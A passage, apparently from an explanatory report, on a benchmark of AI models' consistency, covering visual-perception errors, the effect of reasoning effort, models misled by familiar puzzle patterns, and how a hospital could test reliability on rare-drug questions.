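Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the strictest measure, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on families without images, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on mathematical and algorithmic families from 55% to 98%, but on visual families only from 67% to 70%.

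The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions. Individual human raters got 91% of the original prompts right without tools, which is lower than the best models scored on one attempt. Nobody tested whether the raters would have been right 16 times in a row.

One type of error does resemble the errors models make in rare domains. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. Giving "consideration" its everyday meaning in a contract is a similar mistake. Another language model classified the errors, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that even a strong model can follow a common pattern instead of the text it is given.

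Models could be less consistent in rare domains than on these easy tasks, since they may lack the facts as well as misread the question. A hospital could measure this with the same method. It could write four versions of each question about a rarely prescribed drug, ask each version several times, and count only the drugs for which every answer was right.
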